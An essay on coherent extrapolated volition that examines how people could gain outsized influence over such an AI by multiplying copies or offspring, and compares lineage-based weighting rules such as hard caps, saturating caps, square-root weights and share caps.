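# Weighting extrapolated volitions by lineage rather than by individual

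## Extrapolated volition, equal weight and the incentive to multiply

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders can make it do what they intend. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were closer to the people they wish they were, and then act on the wishes they would have in common. Every living person's wishes count equally, so anyone who can bring many like-minded people into existence gains influence over the outcome. One possible remedy is weighting by lineage, under which a family, or a set of copies of one person, would share a limited amount of influence however many members it had.

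### From one person's wish to humanity's

Extrapolating a volition means asking what someone would choose under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. His volition is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

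Besides the easy case of missing facts, CEV would correct for too little time to think and for desires that a person disowns. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If that hope is extrapolated far enough, his volition no longer includes killing Steve.

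The AI would then look for agreement among billions of such volitions and not act where they disagree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might want protection from a runaway machine but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky meant this only as a first step. The combined volition could replace the whole procedure, including the rules about whose volitions count next time.

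The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates. On Arbital, it consists of currently existing humans, including very young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. It excludes the dead and other mammals because the living can still give them a say if they would decide to on reflection. Small children are included because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and a boundary without exceptions is easier to agree on. A baby born the day before the AI runs therefore adds as much weight to its family as an adult would.

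The case for equal weight rests largely on not being a jerk, a phrase that recurs in both texts. Someone who builds an AI to serve only their friends is being a jerk to everybody else. Yudkowsky denied that the programmers deserve a larger vote than others. He also disliked giving extra weight to the wise and the kind, because somebody would have to define wisdom and kindness, and a programmer who did so would be taking over the world by proxy.

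The other argument for equal weight is that it helps avoid a fight over how the AI starts out. Equality may serve as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out to all of them. If Alice wants the AI to follow her volition alone, Carol and Dennis have no reason to back her over Bob, so extrapolating everyone's volition is the obvious compromise.

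One commenter on the Arbital article argued that people could settle on a rule other than equal weight. A rich person could argue for weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist for counting everyone who ever lived, and a parent of many children for counting the descendants who would have existed. Equal weight also takes influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it may not keep the peace among them. The commenter is right that people could agree on another rule, but it is harder to name one that a stranger with no special claim would accept as readily.

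### What weight means without a majority vote

Yudkowsky ruled out treating coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an election, so weighting everyone equally is not simple. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference among 60%.

The Arbital article borrows a model from moral philosophy to suggest how this could work. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament for deciding how to act when one does not know which moral theory is true. Each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, as the working paper *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* puts it, and the right choice is the one the parliament would reach. If the delegates represent people instead of theories, and each person has the same number of delegates, the result is one possible reading of CEV.

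A person's weight is then a share of bargaining power. In a base of 8.2 billion people, each holds one part in 8.2 billion and can use it on the issues that matter most to them. Committed vegans are few, but most people would gain very little from cruelty to animals in a world where a superintelligence provides for them. The vegans could therefore get that cruelty ended by giving way on almost everything else.

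Bargaining also depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate then becomes dictator, and Thomas Cederborg noticed that this can make even a small minority dangerous. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of the draw is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Because this is below zero, they would give up the entire future to avoid the draw. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this as sufficient reason to reject the random-dictator fallback.

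### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), posted on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem. In 2045, the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked when he proposed CEV, is a week away from running it, and its rival Dr. Evil cannot catch up. He can, however, scan a brain and run it as software, and he reasons that such uploads surely count as human. A trillion copies of himself would outweigh everyone else, but he has storage for only a few hundred.

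He compresses the copies to save space. A trillion identical files take up little more room than one, but the AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy one unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so they compress just enough to fit.

With 8.2 billion other people, the base grows to 1,008.2 billion members, and the others keep 8.2 ÷ 1,008.2 of the weight, or about 0.8%. A few hundred uploads would have given him almost no influence, since 300 of them hold about one part in 27 million of the weight. He would need 8.2 billion copies to match the rest of humanity, but only about 83 million to reach the 1% that is enough for blackmail under a random-dictator fallback.

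In Yudkowsky's illustration, a minority with stronger feelings beats a majority six times its size. Here the copies outnumber ordinary people by about 122 to one, so if numbers and intensity simply multiply, each ordinary person would have to care some 122 times as much as each copy does. Dr. Evil's copies are unlikely to have weak preferences, so strength of feeling probably wouldn't save the minority.

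A commenter called blogospheroid was more reassured by the cautious rules in Yudkowsky's essay, which require less agreement to block a change than to steer the world into one particular future. Those rules would limit what the copies could impose, but they would also let the copies block whatever the other 8.2 billion people agreed on. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules before he finished the essay, because they could make a flawed first version too hard to replace.

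### Would the copies agree, and would they stay evil?

Two commenters under Wei Dai's story, D_Alex and dclayh, thought the wishes of the trillion copies would cancel out, because each copy wants to rule and none wants another copy to rule over it. The coherent wishes of the remaining 1% would then prevail.

The argument works for that particular wish. JoshuaZ answered that it fails if Dr. Evil wants the world to have *a* Dr. Evil in charge, no matter which, or wants the world destroyed, though JoshuaZ thought both were comic-book goals. wedrifid suggested a more ordinary possibility, that Dr. Evil may want the universe arranged to his taste without caring who arranges it, in which case every extra copy helps.

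So it matters a good deal whether a wish refers to the person who holds it. If a trillion people each want to be on the throne, they want a trillion different outcomes, but if they all want every forest left standing, they want the same one.

Even selfish wishes can add up if everyone in the group can have theirs at once. Yudkowsky worried that a selfish 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he called this a real possibility under CEV as he then understood it. In a similar case in the Arbital article, 90% of people would happily permit the enslavement of artificial minds as long as they were the owners. Dr. Evil's copies could make the same kind of deal, in which no copy rules the others and all of them live well at the expense of the 0.8%. Since the first round can rewrite the rules for later rounds, the 0.8% might never get another say.

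Extrapolation might change what Dr. Evil wants, just as it removed Fred's plan to kill Steve. One commenter under the story expected his extrapolated volition to be tolerable, and perhaps even to favour undoing the trick. Baughn replied that it is safer to assume Dr. Evil would still be evil however much he reflected, perhaps because of brain damage. Vladimir Nesov argued that almost nobody lacks sympathy altogether, so even a twisted person's volition would leave others some share of the future, though a far smaller one than his own. Wei Dai replied that people also like to see their enemies suffer, and that this desire would outweigh sympathy if the sympathy were weak enough. Carl Shulman doubted that reflection has so much power, given how little moral philosophy affects the desire for status, even in very intelligent people who are interested in moral philosophy.

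Nobody has run an extrapolation, so both sides are guessing. But the pessimists need much less to be true, since one unreformed person with enough storage would suffice.

Both replies fail against a goal that all the copies can achieve together and that its holder would still endorse after learning every fact and thinking for as long as they liked. Most such goals are not villainous. Suppose a founder believes, after hearing every argument, that the future should contain as many people as possible, while a neighbour would prefer fewer people with longer lives. Neither has necessarily made a mistake that the AI would correct. If the founder has a trillion copies, they all agree, and the neighbour's view loses because fewer people hold it, regardless of its merits. The same can happen with religious and political ideals, to the extent that they do not rest on false beliefs.

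Copying could also skew the outcome unintentionally. Another commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits into trillions of copies to test one hypothesis each, planning to merge them again once they find the answer. If the AI runs before they merge, the scientist's values decide the future. A rule that applied only to people who copy themselves to gain influence would not cover this case.

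### From copies to lineages

Wei Dai traced the problem to two principles that CEV shares with preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. The first is to give people what they want rather than what you think is good for them. The second is to give each individual equal weight when they want different things. Dr. Evil's scheme depends on both, so a remedy can keep the first and change only the second.

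Copying is only one way to change who gets counted. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) describes how people could manipulate any AI that follows the combined values of everyone alive by changing who is alive. They could kill opponents, sterilise them by force, or adopt a policy of raising one group's birth rate. Baum's example of such a policy is Israel's long-standing effort to maintain a Jewish majority. If AI systems themselves count as members of society, copying software onto new hardware would be enough. Births are far slower than copying, but each one adds to the count in the same way.

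The simplest defence is to base the extrapolation on the population at an earlier date, such as the year 2000. A commenter on Wei Dai's story asked why that would be fair, since it rewards whichever groups grew fastest between 1900 and 2000, and how far back the date should be. An early date also excludes everyone born since, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons for including small children.

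Gunnar_Zarncke, in the same thread, compared a place in CEV to an inheritance. Under a simple will, children born to an heir after the testator's death draw on that heir's portion, and the other heirs keep theirs. The lineage proposal treats influence over the AI the same way. A founder and everyone who comes from that founder, by descent, copying or design, share a bounded total weight. Once a lineage has reached its bound, a new member, whether a couple's fifth child or another of Dr. Evil's uploads, changes how the lineage divides its weight but adds little or nothing to the total.

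## How much influence biological offspring could add

Dr. Evil would need technology that doesn't exist yet to make his trillion copies, but people can already have children, and CEV would count each child from birth. Whether ordinary families need a cap therefore depends on how much influence a founder could gain by having very many children.

The share of total weight a founder gains through offspring is roughly *n* × *m* ÷ *N*, where *n* is the number of children, *m* is how well they match the founder, and *N* is the number of people in the extrapolation base. A match of 1 means a child's extrapolated volition would use its weight exactly as the founder's would, and 0 means the child is no closer to the founder than a stranger is. With 1,000 children who match perfectly and a base of 8.2 billion people, the founder gains about 0.00001% of the total weight. A childless neighbour might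 reasonably object that the founder has a thousand times their influence, but the AI would do almost exactly what it would have done anyway.

It takes several generations for a founder to have a large number of descendants. Suppose the founder and every descendant have 100 children each, always with partners from outside the line, while the rest of the base stays at 8.2 billion. The last column below assumes the match is one half for the founder's children and halves with each further generation.

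| Generation | Born in it | Line's share of the base | Founder's gain if the match halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.0000006% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 100 million | 1.2% | 0.08% |

If everyone becomes a parent at 20, the fourth generation arrives 60 years after the first, when most of the line could still be alive. With a perfect match, the line would have passed the 1% needed for blackmail under a random-dictator fallback by then. If the match fades, the founder's gain grows more slowly, but still about fiftyfold per generation. It stops growing only if the number of children multiplied by the match falls below one.

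### Founders with a hundred children or more

The largest families on record today come from sperm donation. On 28 April 2023, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch donor Jonathan Meijer to stop donating. Interaksyon's *Father of hundreds gets sperm donation ban from Dutch court* (2023) reports that the judges said he had fathered between 500 and 600 children around the world. Stichting Donorkind, the Dutch donor-child foundation that brought the case with one of the parents, has since mentioned estimates of 3,000 children in another lawsuit. The foundation is a party to the dispute, so that figure deserves some caution, but even 3,000 children would hold only 0.00004% of the weight.

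Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, announced in July 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that he had helped over a hundred couples in 12 countries and that at least one clinic still offered his frozen sperm. He is also the official father of six children with three partners. The BBC's *Telegram boss to leave fortune to over 100 children he has fathered* reports that all the children are to share an estimated $13.9 billion, though none may have access to it for 30 years.

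Other founders have children through surrogates. At a 2023 hearing in Los Angeles, Xu Bo, a Chinese video game maker, sought parental rights to at least four unborn children, according to *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025). He had at least eight more, born or on the way, and told the judge he wanted about 20, all boys, to take over his business one day. His company said on social media that he has more than 100 children born through surrogacy in the US. It later said that only 12 of them were born there and denied a former girlfriend's claim that he has 300 worldwide, according to *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children* (Burleigh, 2026).

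Xu may not be the most ambitious. The head of a chain of fertility clinics told Long and colleagues that some clients want dozens or even hundreds of children to found "an unstoppable family dynasty". He turned away one businessman who wanted more than 200 at once. The owner of a California agency described helping with an order for 100 children that the client had split among several agencies.

These founders seem to want heirs, and there is no sign that any of them has thought about CEV. But they show that a first generation of 100 is already possible for someone with enough money. At Long and colleagues' top price of $200,000 per child, 100 children would cost $20 million and 10,000 grandchildren $2 billion, which a fortune like Durov's could cover. A million great-grandchildren would cost $200 billion, about 14 times that fortune. The fourth generation would cost $20 trillion and need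 100 million pregnancies, compared with roughly 130 million births a year worldwide.

Donation takes much less of the founder's money and time because other families pay for the children and bring them up. But those families also pass on their own values, so donors can expect these children to share their values less closely than children they raise themselves.

### What reproductive technology might change

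In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from other cells, could remove one limit on family size. Japanese researchers have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but work on human cells is at a much earlier stage. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University announced that it had made 82 working eggs by replacing the nuclei of donated eggs with nuclei from skin cells. About 9% of them developed for roughly six days after fertilisation, with abnormal chromosomes, and the team expected to need at least another decade before trying the method in patients. The method also uses one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would help infertile couples more than someone who wants a million descendants.

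If the technique matures, a woman could have as many genetic children as a male donor can. A founder might also supply both the egg and the sperm. The child would be genetically closer to the founder than an ordinary child is, but would have a high risk of inherited disease.

Someone would still have to carry the pregnancies. In 2017 researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, and in 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration discussed a first human trial of such devices. The devices are for babies born far too early and would take over after about five months of pregnancy, so each child would still need a surrogate until then.

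Embryo selection affects how closely children's values match a founder's more than how many children the founder has. American companies already rank a couple's IVF embryos by their genetic risk of disease, and some also predict height or intelligence. Choosing embryos for their future convictions would work badly at present, because known genetic variants predict very little about anyone's politics. Gene editing might eventually do more. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that people accept education as a way of passing on values but would probably find it more controversial to engineer particular dispositions into eggs and sperm. If a founder did so anyway, the children would be somewhat more like Dr. Evil's copies in sharing the founder's values.

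### How far children share their parents' values

In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child*, M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi (1968) compared 1,669 American high-school seniors with their parents. They found that the students resembled their parents more in party preference than in their views on specific issues. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.47 for party preference, 0.34 for opinions on the government's role in school integration, and 0.05 for opinions on whether to allow speeches against religion.

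Those students mostly still lived at home. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families*, by Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021), covers 394 families whose children were over 30. Because some of the children were adopted, the researchers could separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing, and both mattered for most of the seven attitudes they measured. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while upbringing had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism. So a donor who never meets his children can still expect some resemblance, but not the part that comes from raising them. The same may be true of a founder who leaves child-rearing to nannies. Xu told the judge that he had not yet met several of his children because he had been busy.

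A match of about 0.3 between a parent's views and a child's seems a fair guess for a parent who is around, and less for a donor. With many children, even a match this weak is enough to be dependable. Suppose each child's views lie, on average, three tenths of the way from the typical person's view to the founder's, with random variation around that point. Any one child may well oppose the founder, but among 1,000 children the variation mostly cancels out, and the shared lean is equivalent to 300 perfect supporters.

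Extrapolation could make a child's values match the parent's more closely or less closely. It would remove agreement that rests on a false belief the parent taught the child, and weaken loyalties that the child holds out of habit and would give up after learning more about the alternatives. If people's values converged as they thought for longer, the founder would gain nothing from having children, since strangers would agree with the founder just as much.

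On the other hand, a child may have rejected a parent's view after misunderstanding it, or during a quarrel both would regret, and extrapolation would undo the rejection. Inherited temperament might also survive any amount of reflection. A person who is cautious by nature may still prefer a cautious future after learning every relevant fact.

Children can also help a founder without sharing the founder's ideals, by wanting their own family to do well, but they may compete with one another. If 20 sons each want to run the same company, their wishes cancel out, as they do when Dr. Evil's copies each want the throne. Durov explained his will by saying he didn't want his children to tear each other apart after his death.

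### Dearnaley's exemption for ordinary births

In *3. Uploading* (2023), Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, proposes a special voting rule only for copies: all copies of a person share that person's single vote. A newborn child gets a full vote and full moral weight, and so does each identical twin, even though twins are the closest humans come to producing copies.

Dearnaley argues that having a child to gain an extra vote is so slow, expensive and unreliable that hardly anyone would do it, since the parent must bring the child up for 18 years and hope that it turns out to agree. He compares every other way of making people with raising a child, and argues that society should not let a method create new votes if it is much faster, cheaper or more predictable.

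This is convincing for elections, but CEV counts infants from birth, so the wait shrinks from nearly 19 years to nine months. A founder with enough surrogates could have all the children in the same year, just before the AI runs. A founder interested only in weight could also avoid most of the cost of raising them, which the US Department of Agriculture put at about $234,000 for a child born in 2015 and raised to age 17 in a middle-income family. That would save more than half of the combined cost of surrogacy and upbringing. Uncertainty about how any one child will turn out also matters less, because it averages out over a large family.

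Infants raise a further problem, which doesn't arise in Dearnaley's argument because babies don't vote. A newborn has no political views to extrapolate, so the AI would have to imagine the child growing up, and the result would depend on the upbringing it imagined. If it assumed the upbringing the founder had planned, the founder would get the benefit of 18 years of teaching without having done it. If it assumed a standard upbringing, only the genetic part of the match would remain. A designer who wanted to discourage people from having children to gain influence would have good reason to choose the standard upbringing, but that choice might misrepresent a child who would in fact grow up in the founder's family.

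Counting only adults would bring back Dearnaley's 18-year wait. It would also exclude about two billion children, whom CEV includes on purpose.

An equal count is still protected from mass births mainly by their price. Making up 1% of the weight would take 83 million perfectly matched children, which would mean 83 million pregnancies and a cost of more than $16 trillion. With a match of 0.3, several times as many children would be needed. If the price fell to $1,000 per child, 83 million would cost $83 billion, which the richest people alive could afford. A price that low would require artificial wombs that work from conception, and probably machines to look after the babies. Until then, Dearnaley's exemption does little harm in a CEV, even though two of his three obstacles, time and unpredictability, have mostly gone.

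### Limiting births instead of weight

A society could also keep everyone's weight equal and limit how many people each person may create. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a biochemical reactor that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would soon restrict its use, because otherwise a few enthusiasts who couldn't support their children would bankrupt the welfare system. At one baby every five minutes, a thousand such reactors would produce 83 million babies in under ten months.

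They suggest that prospective parents could be required to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or that the state could issue reproductive permits by quota. A bond protects taxpayers from parents who cannot pay, but it would hardly slow down a billionaire, the person most likely to try this. A quota would apply regardless of wealth. If the founder and every descendant stopped at 25 children, the line would have about 407,000 members after four generations instead of 101 million, and would hold 0.005% of the weight.

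Dutch clinical guidelines allow a sperm donor at most 25 children in 12 families, to limit the risk of incest. DW reports that Meijer got round this limit by donating at several clinics, which was possible because the country had no central register of donors. By 2017 he had 102 known children through 11 Dutch sperm banks, according to Stichting Donorkind, and he continued donating abroad and privately after the Netherlands blacklisted him. In the 2022–23 parliamentary session, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that clinics had no means of sharing data on donors. It proposed a law that would let a central body check that Dutch clinics treated no more than 12 women with one donor's sperm. The Dutch law article *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* cites a June 2025 news report that a popular clinic had knowingly created mass donors for years.

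Surrogacy is no easier to monitor. In CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency to "protect surrogates"* (2026), the head of one American agency says he was unaware that Xu was building a huge family. CBS News' *Their 21 kids were taken by the state* describes another Californian case, in which a household of 21 children, most of them under three, became public only after a baby went to hospital with injuries and the authorities raided the home.

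Permits also restrict what many people regard as a basic freedom, including for parents who have never heard of CEV and simply want a large family. And they come too late for children who already exist. When the judge in Los Angeles refused Xu's request, the surrogates were already pregnant, and the refusal left the children in legal limbo. A cap on weight avoids both problems because nobody has to prevent or punish births. But it would not pay for the children's upbringing, so a society with baby-making reactors would probably need limits on births as well.

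The case for some restriction is stronger with digital minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Human children fall well short of that description for now because they are expensive and their support is only partly reliable. A society could also use both remedies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if someone breaks a ban on mass replication, the law might limit the copies' political power, even though they have the same moral status as anyone else. Otherwise a founder who broke the ban would keep the extra votes.

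## Rules for weighting a lineage

To cap a lineage's weight, the designers of a CEV need a function *f*(*n*) that gives the total weight of a lineage with *n* members. A lineage's share of the outcome is its *f*(*n*) divided by the sum of *f*(*n*) over all lineages in the extrapolation base, so multiplying every weight by ten would leave the shares unchanged.

A base of 1,012 people might consist of three lineages, with 2, 10 and 1,000 members. Counting people equally means *f*(*n*) = *n*, so the largest lineage has 1,000 ÷ 1,012 of the total weight, or 98.8%. The opposite extreme is to give each lineage one unit, or *f*(*n*) = 1. Each lineage then has a third of the total weight, and a member of the largest has 1/500 of the weight of a member of the smallest.

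Giving each part of a divided mind a full share works badly, and so does giving all the parts one share between them. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel 2023) discusses a "fission-fusion monster", an AI that can split into many and merge again. If every part gets a full share, the AI gains by dividing just before a society hands something out. If all the parts get one share, those that have become independent of one another have too little say. Families raise the same difficulty, because a thousand cousins who have never met are clearly not one person, even though Dr. Evil's copies very nearly are.

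### Between one vote each and one vote for all

A hard cap counts every member of a lineage in full up to some number *C* and adds no weight for members beyond it, so *f*(*n*) = min(*n*, *C*). With *C* = 10, the three lineages have 2, 10 and 10 units. The largest has 10 ÷ 22 of the weight, or 45.5%, and its last 990 members don't increase that share. In the imaginary parliament, each member of the two smaller lineages might have 100 delegates and each member of the largest one delegate.

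The result depends on how *C* compares with the sizes of actual lineages. If *C* were 2, all three lineages would reach the cap and each would get a third of the weight, as under one unit per lineage. If *C* were 1,000, the cap would have no effect. A cap of ten would be harsh for some real families, since a woman with three children and nine grandchildren heads a lineage of 13, whose members would each get 10/13 of a full weight. But it would limit Dr. Evil, whose trillion copies would together hold about one part in 820 million of the weight in a world of 8.2 billion other people.

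A saturating cap levels off gradually. It gives a lineage of *n* members a total weight of *f*(*n*) = *Cn* ÷ (*n* + *k*), a curve that biochemists use for the speed of enzyme reactions. The total approaches *C* but never reaches it, and *k* is the size at which a lineage has half of *C*. With *C* = 10 and *k* = 9, a person with no relatives has one unit, a lineage of nine has five, and a lineage of 1,000 has about 9.9.

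Under a geometric discount, each new member of a lineage adds a fixed fraction *r* of the weight the previous one added. The *n*th member adds *r* to the power *n* − 1, so with *r* = 0.9 the first adds 1, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. The lineage's total weight stays below 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 10 in this example.

The same formula appears in a comment under Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), where it applies to welfare rather than votes. Thornley uses imaginary cases of people splitting in two to test theories about the moral importance of creating extra people. The commenter suggested giving full weight to the welfare of the best-off person after a split, a weight of *r* to the next best-off, *r* squared to the one after that, and so on. A vast number of barely happy successors then could not outweigh a single very happy one.

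Welfare provides an order for the discount, from best-off to worst-off, but the members of a lineage have no obvious order except age. With *r* = 0.9, discounting by age would leave the thousandth member with practically nothing. It makes more sense to use the formula only for the lineage's total and divide that total another way.

Finally, a designer could weight a lineage by the square root of *n*, its number of members. A lineage then needs four times as many members to double its weight. The weight grows more slowly than the membership, but it has no upper limit.

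The table gives each lineage's share under all six rules. The last column shows the weight of one member of the smallest lineage divided by the weight of one member of the largest, assuming that every lineage splits its weight equally among its members.

| Rule | *f*(*n*) | 2 members | 10 members | 1,000 members | Smallest vs largest, per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal individuals | *n* | 0.2% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 1 |
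| One unit per lineage | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 500 |
| Hard cap | min(*n*, 10) | 9.1% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 100 |
| Saturating cap | 10*n* ÷ (*n* + 9) | 10.7% | 31.0% | 58.3% | 92 |
| Geometric discount | (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 | 10.3% | 35.4% | 54.3% | 95 |
| Square root | √*n* | 3.9% | 8.7% | 87.4% | 22 |

The largest lineage does better under the two gradual caps than under the hard cap, although its weight is about 10 units in all three cases. The gradual caps also reduce the weight of the lineage of ten to 5.3 or 6.5 units, so the largest lineage has less competition.

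The gradual caps discourage growth earlier than a hard cap does. When a lineage of five gains a sixth member, its total weight rises by a full unit under the hard cap, 0.59 under the geometric discount and 0.43 under the saturating cap. A founder who is still below a hard cap has just as much reason to have another child as under equal counting. But the gradual caps also reduce the weight of ordinary people. In a family of ten, each member has only 65% of a lone person's weight under the geometric discount, and 53% under the saturating cap, even if nobody in the family has ever tried to gain influence.

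This drawback nearly disappears if the limit is high enough. With *C* at one million and *k* at 999,999, each member of a family of ten has more than 99.99% of a full weight, and a trillion copies still have less than a million units between them. With a limit that high, the shape of the curve hardly matters to anyone except the founders of enormous lineages. Any rule that levels off also gives a lineage more total weight if it can pass itself off as several.

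### Why the square root is tempting

Square-root weights have a longer history than the other rules. In 1946 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed them for a world assembly in which each country would cast its votes as a block. If people vote independently, as though each were tossing a coin, one citizen's chance of tipping the country's decision is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. Weighting each country by that square root offsets this, so citizens of large and small countries have about the same influence on the assembly.

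A similar curve appears when each extra vote costs steadily more than the last. *Plurality*, a book about technology and democracy, describes the World Congress in the computer game *Civilization VI*, where each civilisation has one free vote on an issue. The first extra vote costs 10 units of diplomatic favour, the second 20, and so on. Ten extra votes cost 550 units and twenty cost 2,100, so doubling the number costs nearly four times as much. If descendants took the place of diplomatic favour, a lineage's votes would roughly follow the square-root rule.

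Neither precedent fits a lineage of copies very well. Penrose's argument depends on people voting independently, but Dr. Evil's copies would all vote the same way. A rising price works in the game because favour is scarce, whereas copies may cost almost nothing.

Even so, the square root would have stopped Dr. Evil's original plan. His trillion copies would have a weight of one million, about 0.01% of the total if everyone else counted individually. But he could still reach the 1% needed for blackmail with about 6.9 quadrillion copies, nearly 7,000 times as many as in the story, whereas no number of copies would be enough under a real cap.

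### When nobody can agree on *n*

Five of the six formulas require counting a lineage's members, which may be difficult with digital minds. The exception is one unit per lineage. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, mentions that the same program may run in parallel, minds may merge or lose their memories, and copies may lie dormant most of the time. Shulman and Bostrom write that an exact or nearly exact copy might be either a new person or another instance of the old one.

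Differences in running speed complicate the count further. *Ideas wanted* is a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether democracy could survive in a world of uploads. One participant asked whether an upload running at ten times normal speed should get ten times the voting power, since four years under a government would feel like 40 to it. Another pointed out that if uploads could buy speed, this would roughly mean more power for the rich.

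A cap makes these questions less important. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 minds in the largest lineage are running and the others are dormant. Under equal counting, the lineage has 98.8% of the weight if the dormant minds count and 45.5% if they don't. With a hard cap of 10, it has 45.5% either way. Somebody would still have to establish which minds belong to the lineage, but wouldn't need an exact count once the number is clearly above the cap.

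Taking the square root helps less. The same lineage would have 87.4% of the weight if the dormant minds counted and about 41% if they didn't, so its members would still gain a lot by arguing that the dormant minds count.

### Capping a share of the whole

A share cap limits a lineage to a maximum fraction *s* of the base's total weight. Everyone starts with one unit of weight. If a lineage makes up more than *s* of the base, the AI reduces the lineage's total weight to *sR* ÷ (1 − *s*), where *R* is the combined weight of everyone else, so that its share is exactly *s*.

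With *s* = 50% in the example, *R* is 12, so the lineage of 1,000 also gets 12 units. The lineage of ten has 41.7% of the weight and the lineage of two has 8.3%.

A lower cap can require more than one step. If *s* is 40%, reducing the largest lineage to 40% leaves 60% for the other two. Dividing that equally among their 12 members gives the lineage of ten 50%, which is also above the cap. The AI has to reduce that lineage to 40% as well, which leaves 20% for the two members of the smallest lineage. At *s* = one third, every lineage has the same weight. With three lineages, the cap cannot be below one third, because the shares would add up to less than the whole.

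In a base of billions, the problem of too few lineages need not arise unless the rule traces everybody back to a handful of founders. A cap of 0.01% in a base of 8.2 billion would let a lineage have 820,000 members at full weight. Even the highest estimate of Jonathan Meijer's children is far below that. If a founder and every descendant had 100 children, the lineage would pass the cap in the third generation, with about a million descendants. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would share the weight of roughly 820,000 people, so each copy would count for less than a millionth of a person.

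This makes the share cap the easiest rule to combine with equal weight. Most people have relatives and would want to know how a cap of ten on every family affects them, so that rule would reopen the negotiation that equal counting is meant to avoid. With a share cap of 0.01%, the designers could promise one full unit to almost everyone alive and explain what would happen to anyone who tried to create a million supporters.

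A hard cap of 820,000 members would have the same effect today, but the two rules would give different results if the population changed. Suppose the founder of a lineage already at its limit kills opponents, one of the methods on Baum's list, until half of everyone else is dead. Under the hard cap, the lineage's share roughly doubles to 0.02%. Under the share cap, it stays at 0.01%, so the founder gains nothing from the deaths. If the population grew, the hard cap would become stricter, while the share cap would let a lineage grow along with everyone else.

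The choice of *s* also depends on how many founders might work together. If 1% of the weight is dangerous, 100 hostile lineages at 0.01% each are as dangerous as one at 1%. With a cap of 0.0001%, it would take 10,000 lineages to reach 1%, but each lineage could have only 8,200 members at full weight. Some existing clans may be larger than that, depending on how far back one looks for a founder.

A share cap does not discourage a lineage from growing while it is below the limit. A founder with 1,000 children would gain as much from the next one as under equal counting. This seems acceptable because a thousand children add so little to the total, but a critic who objects to any gain from having children would need one of the stricter rules.

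### Heirs by branch or by head

The rules so far set only a lineage's total weight. How the members divide it matters a good deal in an ordinary family, whose members disagree, but makes no difference to outsiders if the members all want the same thing, as Dr. Evil's copies might.

Inheritance law offers two methods for dividing a lineage's weight among its members. Per capita division gives every member the same weight. Per stirpes division, from the Latin for "by the roots", gives each of the founder's children an equal part, which that child's children divide. Suppose a founder had two children, one of whom had one child and the other nine. The founder and both children have died, so the ten grandchildren share the lineage's weight. Per capita, each has a tenth. Per stirpes, the only child has a half and each of the nine siblings has an eighteenth.

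Per capita division gives each cousin the same weight, but a branch of the family can still gain weight by having more children. If both branches had stopped at one grandchild, each would have had half the weight. By having eight more, the second branch raised its share to 90%. Per stirpes division removes that advantage, because the second branch gets half the weight whether it has one grandchild or nine. Gunnar_Zarncke's comparison with an inheritance follows the per stirpes rule.

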